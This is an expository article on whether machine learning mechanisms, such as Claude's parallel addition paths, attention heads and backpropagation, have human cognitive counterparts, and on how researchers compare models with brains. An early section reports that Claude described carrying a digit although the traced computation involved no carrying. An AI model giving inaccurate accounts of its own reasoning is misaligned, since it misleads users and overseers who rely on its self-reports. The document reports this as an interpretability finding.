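# Learning and search mechanisms in machine learning with no human cognitive counterpart

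## What it means for a mechanism to have no human counterpart

Machine learning systems acquire abilities from data, without a programmer writing out the rules. They now translate, play chess and do sums, though not always by the same steps as people. A mechanism is an organised series of steps that turns a given kind of input into a given kind of output. Two mechanisms can produce the same output for every input while sharing few steps.

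Take the sum 36 + 59. The usual way to do it in the head is to add the 6 and the 9, keep the 5, carry 1 and add up the tens. Ashkenazi and Najjar (2018), in *Non-adaptive strategy selection in adults with high mathematical anxiety*, gave 48 students a series of such sums without pencil or paper and asked after each one how they had solved it. On 56% of trials the students described adding the units and then the tens. (Nearly half of these students scored high for mathematical anxiety. The share was 51% among them and 62% among the rest.)

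Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, also gives 95. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced the model's internal steps to that answer and found two parallel computations, one producing a rough total and the other the exact last digit. The steps they traced did not include carrying. Yet when they asked the model how it had got its answer, it described carrying the 1. The likely reason, according to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), is that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but learned to do arithmetic without such a guide.

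People and models each add in more than one way. Ashkenazi and Najjar sorted the methods their students reported into 13 categories. People also count upwards, split a sum at the ten, or round and then correct, so that 48 + 25 becomes 50 + 25 less 2, as Neth and Payne (2025) describe in *Decade effects in mental addition*. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that three other models add by something closer to turning the hands of a clock. Human addition is therefore a family of procedures, and a machine's procedure has a human counterpart if it belongs to that family.

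### Basic vocabulary

An artificial neural network is a large set of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects another. The units form layers, and each layer passes its results to the next.

A network stores what it has learned in its weights. *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022) explains that the weights start out random and that training adjusts them bit by bit, for instance by comparing the network's outputs with correct ones. In most systems, the weights stay fixed during inference, the separate stage in which the trained network is used. The activations, the numbers that the units compute for each input, change from one input to the next. For example, the sums 36 + 59 and 36 + 58 run through the same weights but produce different activations.

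A language model is a network trained largely to predict text. Its input and output are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model uses the tokens so far, called its context, to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software then picks one, adds it to the end and runs the model again. Most language models are transformers, which alternate between attention layers and feed-forward layers. Attention layers move information between token positions, and feed-forward layers process the information at each position. Developers often then use reinforcement learning, in which the system makes attempts, a person or a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely.

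### Marr's three levels

The standard tool for comparing such systems with minds comes from the neuroscientist David Marr, who proposed in 1982 that any information-processing system can be described at three levels. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies these levels to both minds and language models.

The computational level states what problem the system solves and what an ideal solution would be. Marr's example was a cash register. The order in which goods are rung up doesn't change the total, so the rules of arithmetic describe what the machine does, regardless of how it works inside. The algorithmic level describes how the system represents the problem and what steps it takes to solve it. The implementation level describes the physical parts that carry out those steps, such as neurons or circuits. Ku and colleagues use birds to illustrate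 the difference between the computational and algorithmic levels. All birds face the same aerodynamic problem, but different species solve it with different patterns of flapping and soaring.

Whether a model's mechanism has a human counterpart depends on which of these levels we use to describe it. When a student and Claude both work out 36 + 59, they match at the computational level, because both add, and they obviously differ at the implementation level. Only the algorithmic level leaves something to discover, and even there the answer depends on how detailed the description is. "Split the sum into parts, work on each, put the results together" fits both the student and Claude, while "Add the units, carry 1, add the tens" fits only the student. Finer descriptions also separate a student who carries from one who rounds 59 up to 60. Any mechanism therefore has a human counterpart if we describe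 it coarsely enough, and loses it if we add enough detail.

Philosophers have already found problems with defining mechanisms too coarsely. William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale argued in 1999 that different creatures share mental states because they share brain states, provided brain areas are defined partly by what they do. McGrath and Russin (2024), in *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, point out that if this idea is stretched to cover artificial networks, "prefrontal cortex" comes to mean whatever performs executive function (the planning and control of behaviour), and a silicon circuit can then have one. Such a match is uninformative because the definition guarantees it.

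The standard at the fine end comes from the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn. In the 1980s he called two systems weakly equivalent if they produce the same outputs from the same inputs, and strongly equivalent if they also run the same algorithm on the same basic operations. In *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026) consider strong equivalence too demanding for brains and computers, and they are surely right that a transformer is unlikely to meet it. A standard that almost every machine mechanism fails cannot distinguish the mechanisms that have a human counterpart from those that don't. They instead compare systems on seven features of activity, such as producing attempts and revising them after failure. This suits their question of whether a machine really carries out an inquiry or only displays one. It is too coarse here because, on their account,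 a swarm of honeybees choosing a nest site goes through the same cycle as a mathematician at work.

Even at the top level, a system can be described in more than one way. Claude, for example, could be described as adding or as predicting the next token. Ku and colleagues report a case where the choice matters. When researchers asked GPT-4 to count the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but 17% of the time when the answer was 29, presumably because 30 appears more often in text. That gap is much easier to explain if GPT-4 is described as a text predictor than if it is described purely as a counter. A similar difficulty arises with people. *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning* (2020) notes that scholars disagree about whether language serves to structure thought or to communicate.

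A claim that a mechanism has no human counterpart should also specify whether it concerns how a network learns or how the trained network works. According to *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024), earlier writers mostly applied Marr's levels to how a network learns, whereas newer methods let researchers apply them to the trained network itself. An odd way of learning might produce an ordinary way of adding numbers, or the reverse. In *The New Associationism*, Rothschild (2026) deliberately stays at the computational level, where he sees a possible likeness between machines and people in gradual learning driven by error. He also grants that AI systems use learning algorithms with "no known biological implementation". Someone who says that networks learn as people do and someone who says that they learn nothing like people may therefore both have a reasonable case, because they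 are talking about different levels.

### The test for a counterpart

A machine mechanism has no human counterpart when neither psychologists nor neuroscientists have evidence of a human process that reaches the same kind of result through the same kind of steps. A mechanism that differs from a human process only in material or speed still has a human counterpart.

That puts the comparison at the algorithmic level but leaves open how detailed the description should be. A sensible choice is to include steps that have a measurable effect, such as a delay, a typical error or a failure when the step is missing. Carrying in addition is one such step. In Ashkenazi and Najjar's experiment, students with low anxiety took about 5.1 seconds on sums with no carry from the units and 6.9 seconds on sums with one, while anxious students took 7.0 and 10.9 seconds. A description must include carrying to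 explain this delay, but it doesn't need to include every neuron involved, because much of that detail has no bearing on whether the person carried.

Matching outputs cannot establish whether a mechanism has a human counterpart. *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023) gives the example of two clocks that behave alike. Knowing that one is digital is no reason to conclude that the other is too. Marcel Binz and colleagues trained a language model, Centaur, further on more than ten million choices by people in 160 psychology experiments. It predicts choices in tasks outside its training better than models built for those tasks. But Richardson and colleagues cite tests in which Centaur often still fit people's choices after experimenters had removed the task instructions or made them misleading. People presumably choose partly based on what the instructions mean, so Centaur seems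 to reach the same choices by a different mechanism. Shared mistakes are also weak evidence of a shared mechanism because, as the forum post *LLM cognition is probably not human-like* argues, there are many ways to reach a wrong answer, and they need not resemble each other.

The test has three possible results.

Some mechanisms differ from their human counterparts *only in material*, because something else carries out the same steps. McGrath and Russin illustrate this with chess, which people can play with ordinary pieces, with coconuts in the sand or on a computer. Part of the way Claude adds numbers is another example. Lindsey and colleagues note that the model has memorised the sums of one-digit numbers, as many people have, so looking up 6 + 9 has a human counterpart even though no biological neurons are involved.

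A mechanism can lack a human counterpart because people perform the same function by a different procedure. One candidate is adding numbers by computing a rough total and the exact last digit in parallel, then combining them. People estimate totals and work out last digits, but there seems to be no documented habit of doing both at once and combining the results. The test can therefore give different results for different parts of the same addition, which is why it applies to a mechanism and not to a whole system.

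A mechanism can lack a human counterpart because it performs a function that humans do not perform at all. For example, a developer can copy a network's weights onto a second machine, and the copy has every ability of the original. People teach one another skills slowly and imperfectly, but they do not duplicate the part of the brain that holds a skill.

One objection to the rule about material and speed concerns the amount of data a learner needs. *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* stresses that artificial networks need many orders of magnitude more data than people do, and concludes that a child learning a language and a GPT model in training are solving different learning problems. If so, what looks like a difference of scale is already a difference at the computational level. This is a fair point about the problem, but the steps may still be the same, since a learner could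 in principle follow one procedure on a little data or a lot.

The other objection concerns the word "material". *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a work on AI consciousness, criticizes Marr's implementation level for combining a system's internal causal structure, the functions of a living organism, and the organism's ties to its environment. Having silicon in place of neurons is different from having no body to keep alive. This distinction hardly matters for mental arithmetic, but if a human process depends on hunger or movement, removing the body may also remove some of the steps. The difference would then be one of procedure, not just material.

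### One person, many people, people with tools

Whether a mechanism has a human counterpart also depends on whether it is compared with a person or a group. In the strict sense, a human counterpart is a process in one person's mind. But groups can carry out procedures that no member performs alone or even knows about. Ant colonies are the clearest case. Richardson and colleagues describe them solving routing problems through local contacts, without any single ant representing the solution. A scientific community likewise spreads a problem over many people, keeps the results that survive criticism and builds on them for longer than any member lives. An AI system that generates thousands of candidate answers, scores them and develops the best ones resembles a research field much more closely than it does a single researcher, so it can have a collective counterpart even if it has no individual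 one.

The choice of human comparison matters for small tasks too. The post on LLM cognition compares a model's probabilities for the next token with those that one person would write down after some thought. A commenter objected that asking someone for explicit probabilities forces them to build a deliberate model of the situation, and suggested that snap guesses from many experienced programmers would be a fairer comparison. Pooled guesses form a distribution over answers, which is what the model computes each time it runs.

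Tools raise the same problem. GPT-4 with a program that executes code is a different system from GPT-4 alone, as the same commenter remarked, and the fair comparison for it is a person at a computer. Ashkenazi and Najjar took away pencil and paper because they wanted to study what people do in their heads. Still, the boundary between mind and tool can shift with practice. Neth and Payne cite research on Chinese abacus experts whose errors in mental arithmetic could be explained as misplaced beads on an imagined abacus. A procedure first done on a physical abacus had become part of how these experts think, so it counts as an established human process.

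### Why "no known counterpart" is the weaker claim

Failing to find a matching human process does not show that none exists, because much of human cognition remains unexplained at the level of procedure. Rothschild writes that science lacks a well-developed theory of the mechanisms behind human learning, and that it is still largely an open question which computations people use to acquire language or learn to recognise objects. Neth and Payne report that researchers still dispute why people take longer to add 4 + 5 than 2 + 3.

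The success of neural networks has, if anything, made it harder to infer people's mental processes from their behaviour. Psychologists long took certain patterns in human behaviour as signs that people follow symbolic procedures, manipulating something like the formulas of logic or grammar. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) argues that modern networks undermine much of this evidence because they behave similarly. On this view, a symbolic system may correctly describe the problem people solve but not the steps they take to solve it. This does not show that the brain works like a transformer, because the same behaviour is compatible with many internal structures, as *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought* (2025) observes, and the failure of one proposed structure does not establish another.

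Addition shows why it is hard to tell whether a mechanism has a human counterpart. The evidence that people carry comes partly from their own reports, but Claude also reported carrying, even though it seems to add differently. Human reports have more support, since people take longer over sums with a carry. But the delay shows only that carrying, or something that goes with it, takes time. People may also form a rough estimate in parallel, outside awareness, that helps settle the answer. If neuroscientists found such an estimate, Claude's procedure would seem much less strange.

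Knowledge of the machine side is incomplete too. Lindsey and colleagues say that their tracing method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they have tried, and that even the successes capture only a small fraction of what the model does. A claim that a machine uses a different procedure therefore depends on partial accounts of both the model and the brain, and a discovery about either could overturn it. A claim that people do not perform a function at all is safer because it doesn't depend on knowing the brain's procedure. For example, we can see that one person cannot copy a skill into another without knowing how neurons store it.

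## How researchers detect differences between models and brains

Researchers need to know the steps that both the model and the brain take to decide whether a mechanism has a human counterpart. The model is much easier to study because a computer can store every activation in the network, and researchers can overwrite any of them during a run and see the effect on the answer. Nobody can do that to a person doing arithmetic, so comparisons with brains still rely mostly on recordings.

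*Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?* (Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues, 2026) illustrates most of these methods. The study compared language models' activations with people's brain activity on a puzzle that both can do. Each puzzle shows seven symbols and leaves out the eighth. In the pattern AAABAAA the answer is B, so "hat hat hat risk hat hat hat" continues with "risk". There are eight patterns, and the words change from puzzle to puzzle, so knowing the words doesn't help.

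They compared attention heads, the components of a transformer that copy information from certain earlier tokens to the current one. Each attention layer contains many heads, and Llama-3.1-70B, the model they studied most closely, has 5,120 in total.

### Probing: is the information there?

A probe is a small separate classifier that researchers train to predict some property of the input from a model's activations. If the probe also works on new inputs, the activations contain information about that property. Pinier and colleagues trained a probe on the outputs of 73 attention heads in the later layers of Llama-3.1-70B. It identified which of the eight patterns a puzzle followed with 100% accuracy, compared with 12.6% for a chance baseline.

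That suggests, but does not prove, that the model solves the puzzle by recognising the pattern. When the researchers switched off 130 other heads, the model's accuracy fell from 70.5% to 65.0%, but the probe was still right every time. Switching off a different set of 130 lowered the model's accuracy by 15 points, and again the probe made no mistakes. In both cases, the model got worse at the puzzle without losing the information the probe measured.

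A probe shows only that information is present, not that the system uses it. Similarly, fan noise can indicate a computer's workload, but the computer doesn't use the noise to calculate.

### Ablation and activation patching: does the model use it?

Ablation means switching off a component to see what the model can no longer do. Pinier and colleagues set the outputs of chosen heads to zero and gave the model the puzzles again. They removed more and more heads, each time comparing the result with removing the same number at random, because a model gets worse when it loses enough heads, whichever ones they are. Removing 800 random heads from Llama-3.1-70B, about a sixth of the total, typically lowered its accuracy from 71.5% to below 50%.

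Ablation can understate or overstate an attention head's importance. Zeroing a useful head may barely reduce performance if other heads do the same job. Performance may also drop sharply when the head wasn't essential, because zeroing it can disrupt later layers, which never received such input in training.

Activation patching is more precise. It inserts activations from one run into another to see which components change the answer. For a single head, the procedure goes like this:

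1. Run the model on a set of clean prompts. Each contains three solved puzzles and one unsolved puzzle, all with the same pattern. Record the head's output at the last token, just before the answer, and average it over the prompts.
2. Make a corrupted version of each prompt. Replace the first part of every puzzle (the AAAB in AAABAAA) with a random choice of the same words, and give the solved puzzles random answers. The vocabulary and layout stay the same, but the pattern is gone.
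3. Run the model on a corrupted prompt and note the probability it gives to the original correct answer, such as "risk".
4. Run the same corrupted prompt again, but replace this one head's output with the clean average from step 1.
5. Note how much the probability of "risk" rises, and average the rise over many prompts. This is the head's patching score.

The runs in steps 3 and 4 differ only in the output of one head, so any rise must come from that output. The heads with the highest scores are called function-vector heads because their outputs can encode which task the model should do.

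Repeating this for 5,120 heads and hundreds of prompts takes a lot of computing. For most models, Pinier and colleagues used a faster estimate called attribution patching. It calculates how steeply the answer's probability changes with a head's output and multiplies that slope by how much the replacement would change the output. In Llama-3.1-70B, the estimates correlated at .983 with the results of real patching, and the two methods agreed on 95% of the top 20 heads. They agreed less on the order of all the heads (.60), presumably because most heads have such tiny effects that small errors can change their order.

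### Attribution graphs: by what steps?

Patching identifies which components matter but not how they work together. Attribution graphs are meant to show this, and *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains how to build them.

Single neurons make poor building blocks for such a graph because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The researchers therefore train a second network to reproduce the outputs of the model's feed-forward layers using "features". Few features are active at once, and many correspond to something a person can name, such as Texas. The second network for Claude 3.5 Haiku has up to 30 million features.

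For a given prompt, each active feature becomes a point in the graph. An arrow from one feature to another shows how much the first adds to the second, calculated as the first feature's activation multiplied by the strength of the connection. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so the researchers keep only the most influential parts. This typically removes about 90% of the points and loses 20% of the behaviour that the graph explains.

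Lindsey and colleagues applied the method to a simple case. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the model correctly added "Austin". The model could have memorised a similar sentence, or worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin. The graph contained both a shortcut and the two-step route.

The researchers then tested the two-step route by intervening in Claude itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features became weaker, but the features for naming a capital hardly changed. When they suppressed the Texas features and switched on the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This result is hard to explain if the model had only memorised a sentence about Dallas. The swap is a form of activation patching, applied to a step that the researchers had predicted from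 the graph.

Of these methods, attribution graphs come closest to what researchers need to compare models with people, because they yield an ordered series of steps. Lindsey and colleagues used them to find the two parallel paths by which Claude adds numbers.

However, the graph describes a stand-in for the model. Ameisen and colleagues tested their best stand-in for a small 18-layer model on text where the original had predicted the next token correctly but without great confidence, and the two models' top predictions matched only half the time. For each prompt they study, the researchers add correction terms that make the stand-in's outputs match the original's exactly, but nobody can interpret those terms. They also copy the attention patterns from the original model, so the graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why it moved. This is a serious gap for anyone trying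 to explain attention heads.

### Comparing activations with brain recordings

There are two common ways to compare a model with a brain, and both start by giving them the same stimuli.

One method is to predict neural responses from model activations. Researchers record a neuron's response to each of many images and fit a regression that predicts the response as a weighted sum of the model's activations. They then test the regression on images not used to fit it. *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (2026) splits the data into ten parts, tests on each in turn, and corrects for noise in the recordings.

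The best-known benchmark of this kind is Brain-Score. According to *Brain-Like Object Recognition with High-Performing Shallow Recurrent ANNs* (2019), monkeys saw each of 2,560 images for a tenth of a second. Electrodes recorded from 88 sites in visual area V4 and 168 in the inferior temporal (IT) cortex, a later area that helps recognise objects. A model's score for each area is the correlation between predicted and actual responses at the median site.

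The other method compares similarity matrices, which are tables of how alike the responses to different stimuli are. Pinier and colleagues used eight patterns, and for each of the 28 possible pairs they calculated how much people's brain signals differed, as 1 minus the correlation between the two signals. They did a similar calculation for each head's outputs, then checked whether the pairs that differed most in the brain also differed most in the head. This method doesn't require matching individual neurons to specific parts of the model.

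Either method can give a high score even when the brain and the model use different procedures. For example, a neuron might respond to the sum of two quantities that a model stores separately and never adds. The regression will still predict the neuron perfectly, because it can do the addition itself as part of the researchers' analysis.

A strict one-to-one matching of units would prevent this but isn't realistic, because even two people's brains don't match neuron for neuron. As a compromise, Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025), in *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, propose finding the strictest type of mapping that still predicts one animal's responses from another's, then using that type to map from model to brain and from brain to model. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) proposes a similar standard, that a model should differ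 from a brain no more than brains differ from each other. Such mappings can pick up some details of mechanism. In a simulated population of networks, Thobani and colleagues got better predictions when they accounted for how each unit turns its input into output.

Two systems can produce similar similarity matrices for different reasons. For instance, one may respond to the arrangement of the symbols and the other to the difficulty of the puzzle. Kriegeskorte Lab's *New Publication*, a notice of a recent review, warns that very different models can look equally consistent with the data. The review discusses choosing stimuli for which the competing models make different predictions.

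### Do brain-like heads do the work?

Researchers often take a match between a model and a brain as a sign that the two share some computation. If that were right, the parts of a model that most resemble brain activity should be among the parts it needs. Pinier and colleagues tested this prediction directly.

The brain data came from an earlier experiment by several of the same researchers. They had recruited 25 adults to solve up to 400 puzzles made of icons, although five dropped out before the last session. Electrodes on the scalp recorded electrical brain activity (EEG) while a camera tracked the participants' eyes. Each time someone's gaze landed on an icon, the researchers kept the next 0.6 seconds of signal from 17 electrodes at the front of the scalp. They averaged these signals across the whole group to get one waveform per pattern. A head's brain score measures how well its similarity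 matrix matches the matrix from these waveforms.

The 17 language models had between 3 billion and 72 billion parameters and solved between 25% and 87.5% of the puzzles. The correlation between brain scores and patching scores across heads was close to zero, averaging .017 and ranging from −.017 to .077 between models.

The researchers also ranked the heads by each of several scores and removed them in that order. The concept score in the table measures how consistently a head's output reflects the pattern across puzzles that use English words, German words or symbols.

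| Order in which heads were removed | Largest accuracy loss beyond random removal (points) | Share of heads removed at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Patching score (function-vector heads) | 42.6 | 12.5% |
| Concept score | 20.7 | 19.5% |
| Brain score | 12.8 | 24.5% |
| Attention to repeated symbols | 11.2 | 15.5% |
| Attention to the odd symbol out | 0.3 at most | any |

Removing the brain-like heads did more damage than removing random heads in 15 of the 17 models, over the first 30% of heads removed. But at its peak, the extra damage was less than a third of that from removing function-vector heads, and reaching that peak took nearly twice as many heads. In Llama-3.1-70B, removing 125 heads chosen by patching score pushed accuracy below 25%, the level of random guessing among the four options.

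The last row of the table covers heads that put most of their attention on the symbol that appears only once, such as the B in AAABAAA. People look there too, and these heads' attention correlated with people's gaze in all 17 models (.373 on average). But removing these heads generally did less harm than removing heads at random.

The puzzles can't show that people use the odd symbol and models ignore it, because in five of the eight patterns the odd symbol is also the answer. The match with human gaze averaged .47 on those five patterns and .12 on the other three, so people may look at the symbol because they have already solved the puzzle. The function-vector heads also attended to the symbol on the same five patterns, so where a head attends doesn't show whether it contributes to the answer. Pinier and colleagues suggest that the less useful heads may be a by-product of transformer design,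 since every head has to attend to something.

The evidence for this result is limited to one kind of puzzle and one set of brain data, averaged over the group and reduced to 28 numbers that aren't independent of each other. The researchers note that the EEG signal can reflect looking, attention and difficulty as well as reasoning. They also cite work that seems to conflict with their result, in which models became worse at language tasks after being trained to match brain activity poorly. They see no contradiction, because that work changed whole models during training and did not rank individual heads.

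The experiment weakens the case for inferring shared computation from resemblance, since an attention head can closely resemble the brain data and still contribute little to the answer. It does not show that people solve the puzzle by a different procedure, because the heads that contribute most to the answer might resemble some part of human reasoning that the frontal EEG did not capture.

### Prediction in both directions

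Researchers usually predict neurons' activity from a vision model's units with regression. To look for differences, Muzellec and Kar (2025), in *Reverse Predictivity*, also predicted the units from neurons in the inferior temporal (IT) cortex of macaques. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the final version on 25 March 2026, according to SciTechDaily.

The two directions gave very different results. Models that explained about half of the image-to-image variance in the neurons' responses often contained units that the researchers could not predict from the neurons. When they predicted one monkey's neurons from another's, the two directions worked about equally well.

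The earlier example of the sum shows how such a gap can arise. Anyone who knows two quantities can work out their sum, but the sum alone doesn't reveal the two quantities. Similarly, a model that contains everything the neurons respond to, plus much else, will score well on the usual test and badly on the reverse one.

The test used 1,320 photographs and realistic synthetic images of objects such as bears, faces and chairs, along with 300 drawings, outlines and other altered versions. The recordings came from 288 sites in two macaques, according to an earlier conference abstract, *Beyond One-Way Mapping* (Muzellec and Kar, 2025). Muzellec and Kar also had 80 people tell the same objects apart. The 10% of model units most closely linked to the neurons predicted people's performance better than the 10% least closely linked. So the units more closely linked to the monkeys' neurons also seem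 to be more relevant to human vision.

A few hundred recording sites are a tiny sample of the IT cortex, whereas researchers can read every unit in a model. Some model units might therefore look unpredictable only because no electrode was near the relevant neurons. The comparison between monkeys doesn't fully rule this out, because it uses small samples on both sides.

The gap also depends on how the model was trained. In *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski (2026) added a penalty to the training of a vision network that learns without labels by matching altered copies of the same image. The penalty concentrated the variation in the network's activations into fewer dimensions, and the share of variance in its units that macaque neurons could explain rose from 12% to 29%.

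Kostousov and colleagues report that their combined score, the harmonic mean of the two directions, rose from about 20% to 31%. If the reverse score went from 12% to 29%, the forward score, which measures how well the model predicts the brain, must have fallen from more than 50% to roughly a third. That seems larger than the "modest" loss they describe. The two directions became more equal partly because the model got worse at predicting the brain. Still, changing the training without changing the network's architecture can shift the gap considerably, so its size is not a fixed property of artificial vision.

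These recordings come from monkeys, but the claim at issue is about people. *Cross-Species RSA Reveals Conserved Early Visual Alignment but Divergent Higher-Area Rankings* (2026) found that human and macaque data agree on how brain-like different models are in early visual areas but not in higher ones, which include the IT cortex. *Task-Driven Recurrent Demands Reduce ANN Alignment with Primate IT* tested 38 networks against two macaques and reports that models match the neurons less well when the animals are doing a task than when they are just looking at pictures.

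Human brain scans also show a mismatch with models. In *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity*, Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026) studied brain regions that respond most strongly to faces, bodies or scenes. Trained vision networks develop units with the same preferences. The researchers compared responses to 515 images in eight people and dozens of networks. After correction for noise, the typical correlation between one person's face region and another's was .98, and the correlations for bodies and scenes were just as high. The best network fell short of the human level by .32 for faces, .25 for bodies and .31 for scenes.

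Dipani and Ratan Murty then tried to predict the brain regions' responses from the networks with and without these units. The units were neither necessary nor sufficient for good predictions. A "face unit" in a network and a face region in the brain both prefer faces, but they rank individual images differently, and the preference alone is little evidence of how either one works.

### Adversarial images

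Researchers can also look for differences without recording brain activity, by finding inputs that people and models respond to differently. An adversarial image is an ordinary picture with a small change designed to make a network mislabel it. To create one, a program calculates whether raising or lowering each pixel's value would increase the network's score for a wrong label, then changes the value slightly in that direction. The network may then label a dog as a cat with high confidence, while a person still sees a dog.

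In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argued that networks mislabel subtly altered images because they respond to informative patterns, not because of a simple malfunction, as it first seemed. They altered training images so that a network would mislabel them, then gave each image that wrong label. An altered dog, for example, was labelled a cat. To a person, the new training set seemed full of mistakes, but a new network trained on it did far better than chance at labelling ordinary, unaltered photographs. The faint patterns added to the dog images must therefore carry real information about what cats look like, which networks pick up and people apparently don't use.

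Later work found that the kind of faint alteration that can completely reverse a network's answer also influences people, though only slightly. In 2023 Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues showed people two versions of the same picture, each altered differently, and asked questions such as which one looked more like a cat. Although neither version looked like a cat, people chose the one altered towards "cat" somewhat more often than chance, even when the alterations were very small.

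So these patterns do affect people, but people seem to give them far less weight than models do. This is evidence about which information affects the answer, but not about the steps either system takes. The difference in weight may be related to the gap in reverse prediction, because Muzellec and Kar list robustness to adversarial images among the factors that influence how well neurons predict a network's units. Some of the unpredictable units may respond to the faint patterns that people barely use, but nobody can tell that from the overall scores.

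## Backpropagation and learning from scored attempts

During training, a network's weights come to encode the faint patterns that it uses and people barely notice. At each step, the software has to work out which of perhaps billions of weights to change, in which direction and by how much. This is the credit assignment problem. Brains face it too, because strengthening one synapse (a junction between two neurons) can affect behaviour in ways that are hard to predict.

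### How a network decides which weights to change

Almost all large networks solve this problem with backpropagation, which calculates the gradient by passing error signals backwards through the network. A chain of two weights is enough to show how it works.

The input is 1. The first weight is 0.5, so the middle unit has the value 0.5. The second weight is 2, so the output is 1. The target is 2, and the error is half the squared difference between output and target, which is ½ × (1 − 2)² = 0.5.

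The gradient gives the rate at which this error would rise if each weight increased slightly:

1. The output minus the target is −1, so a slightly higher output would lower the error.
2. The second weight multiplies the middle value, 0.5. Its gradient is −1 × 0.5 = −0.5.
3. The first weight multiplies the input, 1, and the second weight then doubles the effect. The first weight's gradient is −1 × 2 × 1 = −2.

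Training moves each weight a small step against its gradient. With a step size of 0.1, the weights become 0.7 and 2.05, the output rises to 1.435, and the error falls from 0.5 to about 0.16.

The first weight's gradient depends on the value of the second. If the weights had been −0.5 and −2, the input, output and error would be the same. But the first weight's gradient would be +2, so training would have to lower that weight instead of raising it.

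The same rule works for whole layers. Von Hünerbein, Benitez and colleagues (2026), in *Dendritic structure enables powerful plasticity*, write it as:

e = φ′(u) · Wᵀe↑

Here e↑ is the list of errors in the next layer up, W is the table of weights leading to that layer, and φ′(u) is how steeply each unit's output changes with its input (always 1 in the chain above). For example, if a unit has connections of 2 and −1 to two units with errors of −1 and 3, the weighted sum is 2 × (−1) + (−1) × 3 = −5, and the unit's error is −5 times its slope. The T means the table is transposed, with its rows and columns swapped, because the backward pass adds up the connections leaving each unit rather than those entering it. Each weight's gradient is then the error of the unit it feeds, multiplied by the activation of the unit it comes from.

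According to *Energy-Based Dynamical Models for Neurocomputation, Learning, and Optimization* (2026), backpropagation calculates all the gradients with about as much computation as one forward pass, because the computer works out each unit's error once and reuses it for all the weights entering that unit. Estimating the gradients by nudging one weight at a time would take a separate run for each weight. When a language model learns from text, the target is the token that came next. The software averages the gradients over many examples, usually spread across many machines.

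### Four objections from biology

*Simulated Language Acquisition in a Biologically Realistic Model of the Brain* (2025) states that backpropagation "has never been observed in the animal brain". Many neuroscientists doubt that it ever will be, for reasons that go back to Francis Crick's 1989 criticisms, but each of the main objections now has at least a partial answer.

One obstacle to backpropagation in the brain is the weight transport problem. In the chain, the second weight carries activity forwards and errors backwards, but synapses generally work in one direction (Etter, 2025, *The brain as a blueprint*). A brain could have separate return connections, but something would have to keep each one matched to its forward connection as learning changed both.

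The return weights don't have to match the forward weights exactly. Feedback alignment sends errors back through fixed random weights, and the forward weights adapt to them. Suppose the return connection in our chain has a weight of −1 instead of 2. The first weight then moves the wrong way, and the output falls from 1 to about −1.7. But once the first weight is negative, updates push the second weight down until it is also negative, like the return weight. With small enough steps, the weights settle at about −2.43 and −0.82, and the output reaches 2.

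Other methods show that return weights can learn to match forward weights without copying them. The Kolen–Pollack method applies the same updates to both sets of weights, so they gradually converge. The Weight Mirror method sends noise through a layer and estimates each forward weight from how the next layer's input varies with the noise. Ikemoto (2026) objects in *Reconstructing Backpropagation from Forward Fluctuations in Noise-modulated Neural Networks* that both methods need an extra process outside normal learning and use.

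The second objection is that backpropagation isn't local. A synapse has access to the activity of the two neurons it connects, but backpropagation also requires an error signal that depends on all the later layers. Predictive coding is meant to make that error available locally. Each layer predicts the activity of the next, and separate error neurons represent the difference between predicted and actual activity.

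In the chain, we would hold the output at the target of 2 and let the middle unit settle where the total squared prediction error is smallest. That happens at 0.9, a compromise between the 0.5 predicted from the input and the 1 that would predict the output exactly. The middle unit's error is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, and the output's is 2 − 1.8 = 0.2. Each weight changes in proportion to the error of the unit it feeds multiplied by the activity it carries, which gives 0.4 for the first weight and 0.18 for the second. Both changes are in the right direction, but their ratio differs from backpropagation's four to one. The second weight still affects where the middle unit settles, but the first weight's update uses only quantities at either end of its own connection.

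*The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (Al Mubasher and Awad, 2026) reports that predictive coding gives the same gradients as backpropagation under special assumptions. The version that does so took about 100 times as much computation in tests on small images.

The third objection is that errors become available only after activity has passed through the whole network. A computer can store the activations until then, but von Hünerbein and colleagues point out that a brain's activity may have changed by the time the errors arrive. They suggest that neurons avoid this problem by handling activity and errors at the same time in different parts of the cell. The cell body could carry the activity while the dendrites, the branches that receive input, carry the error.

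*Towards deep learning with segregated dendrites* describes an early model of this kind, which still compared the dendrites' signals across separate phases. Newer models can work without these phases. In *Cellular and subcellular specialization enables biology-constrained deep learning*, the error in a dendrite is the excitation from higher layers minus the inhibition from nearby neurons, so there is no error when the two cancel out.

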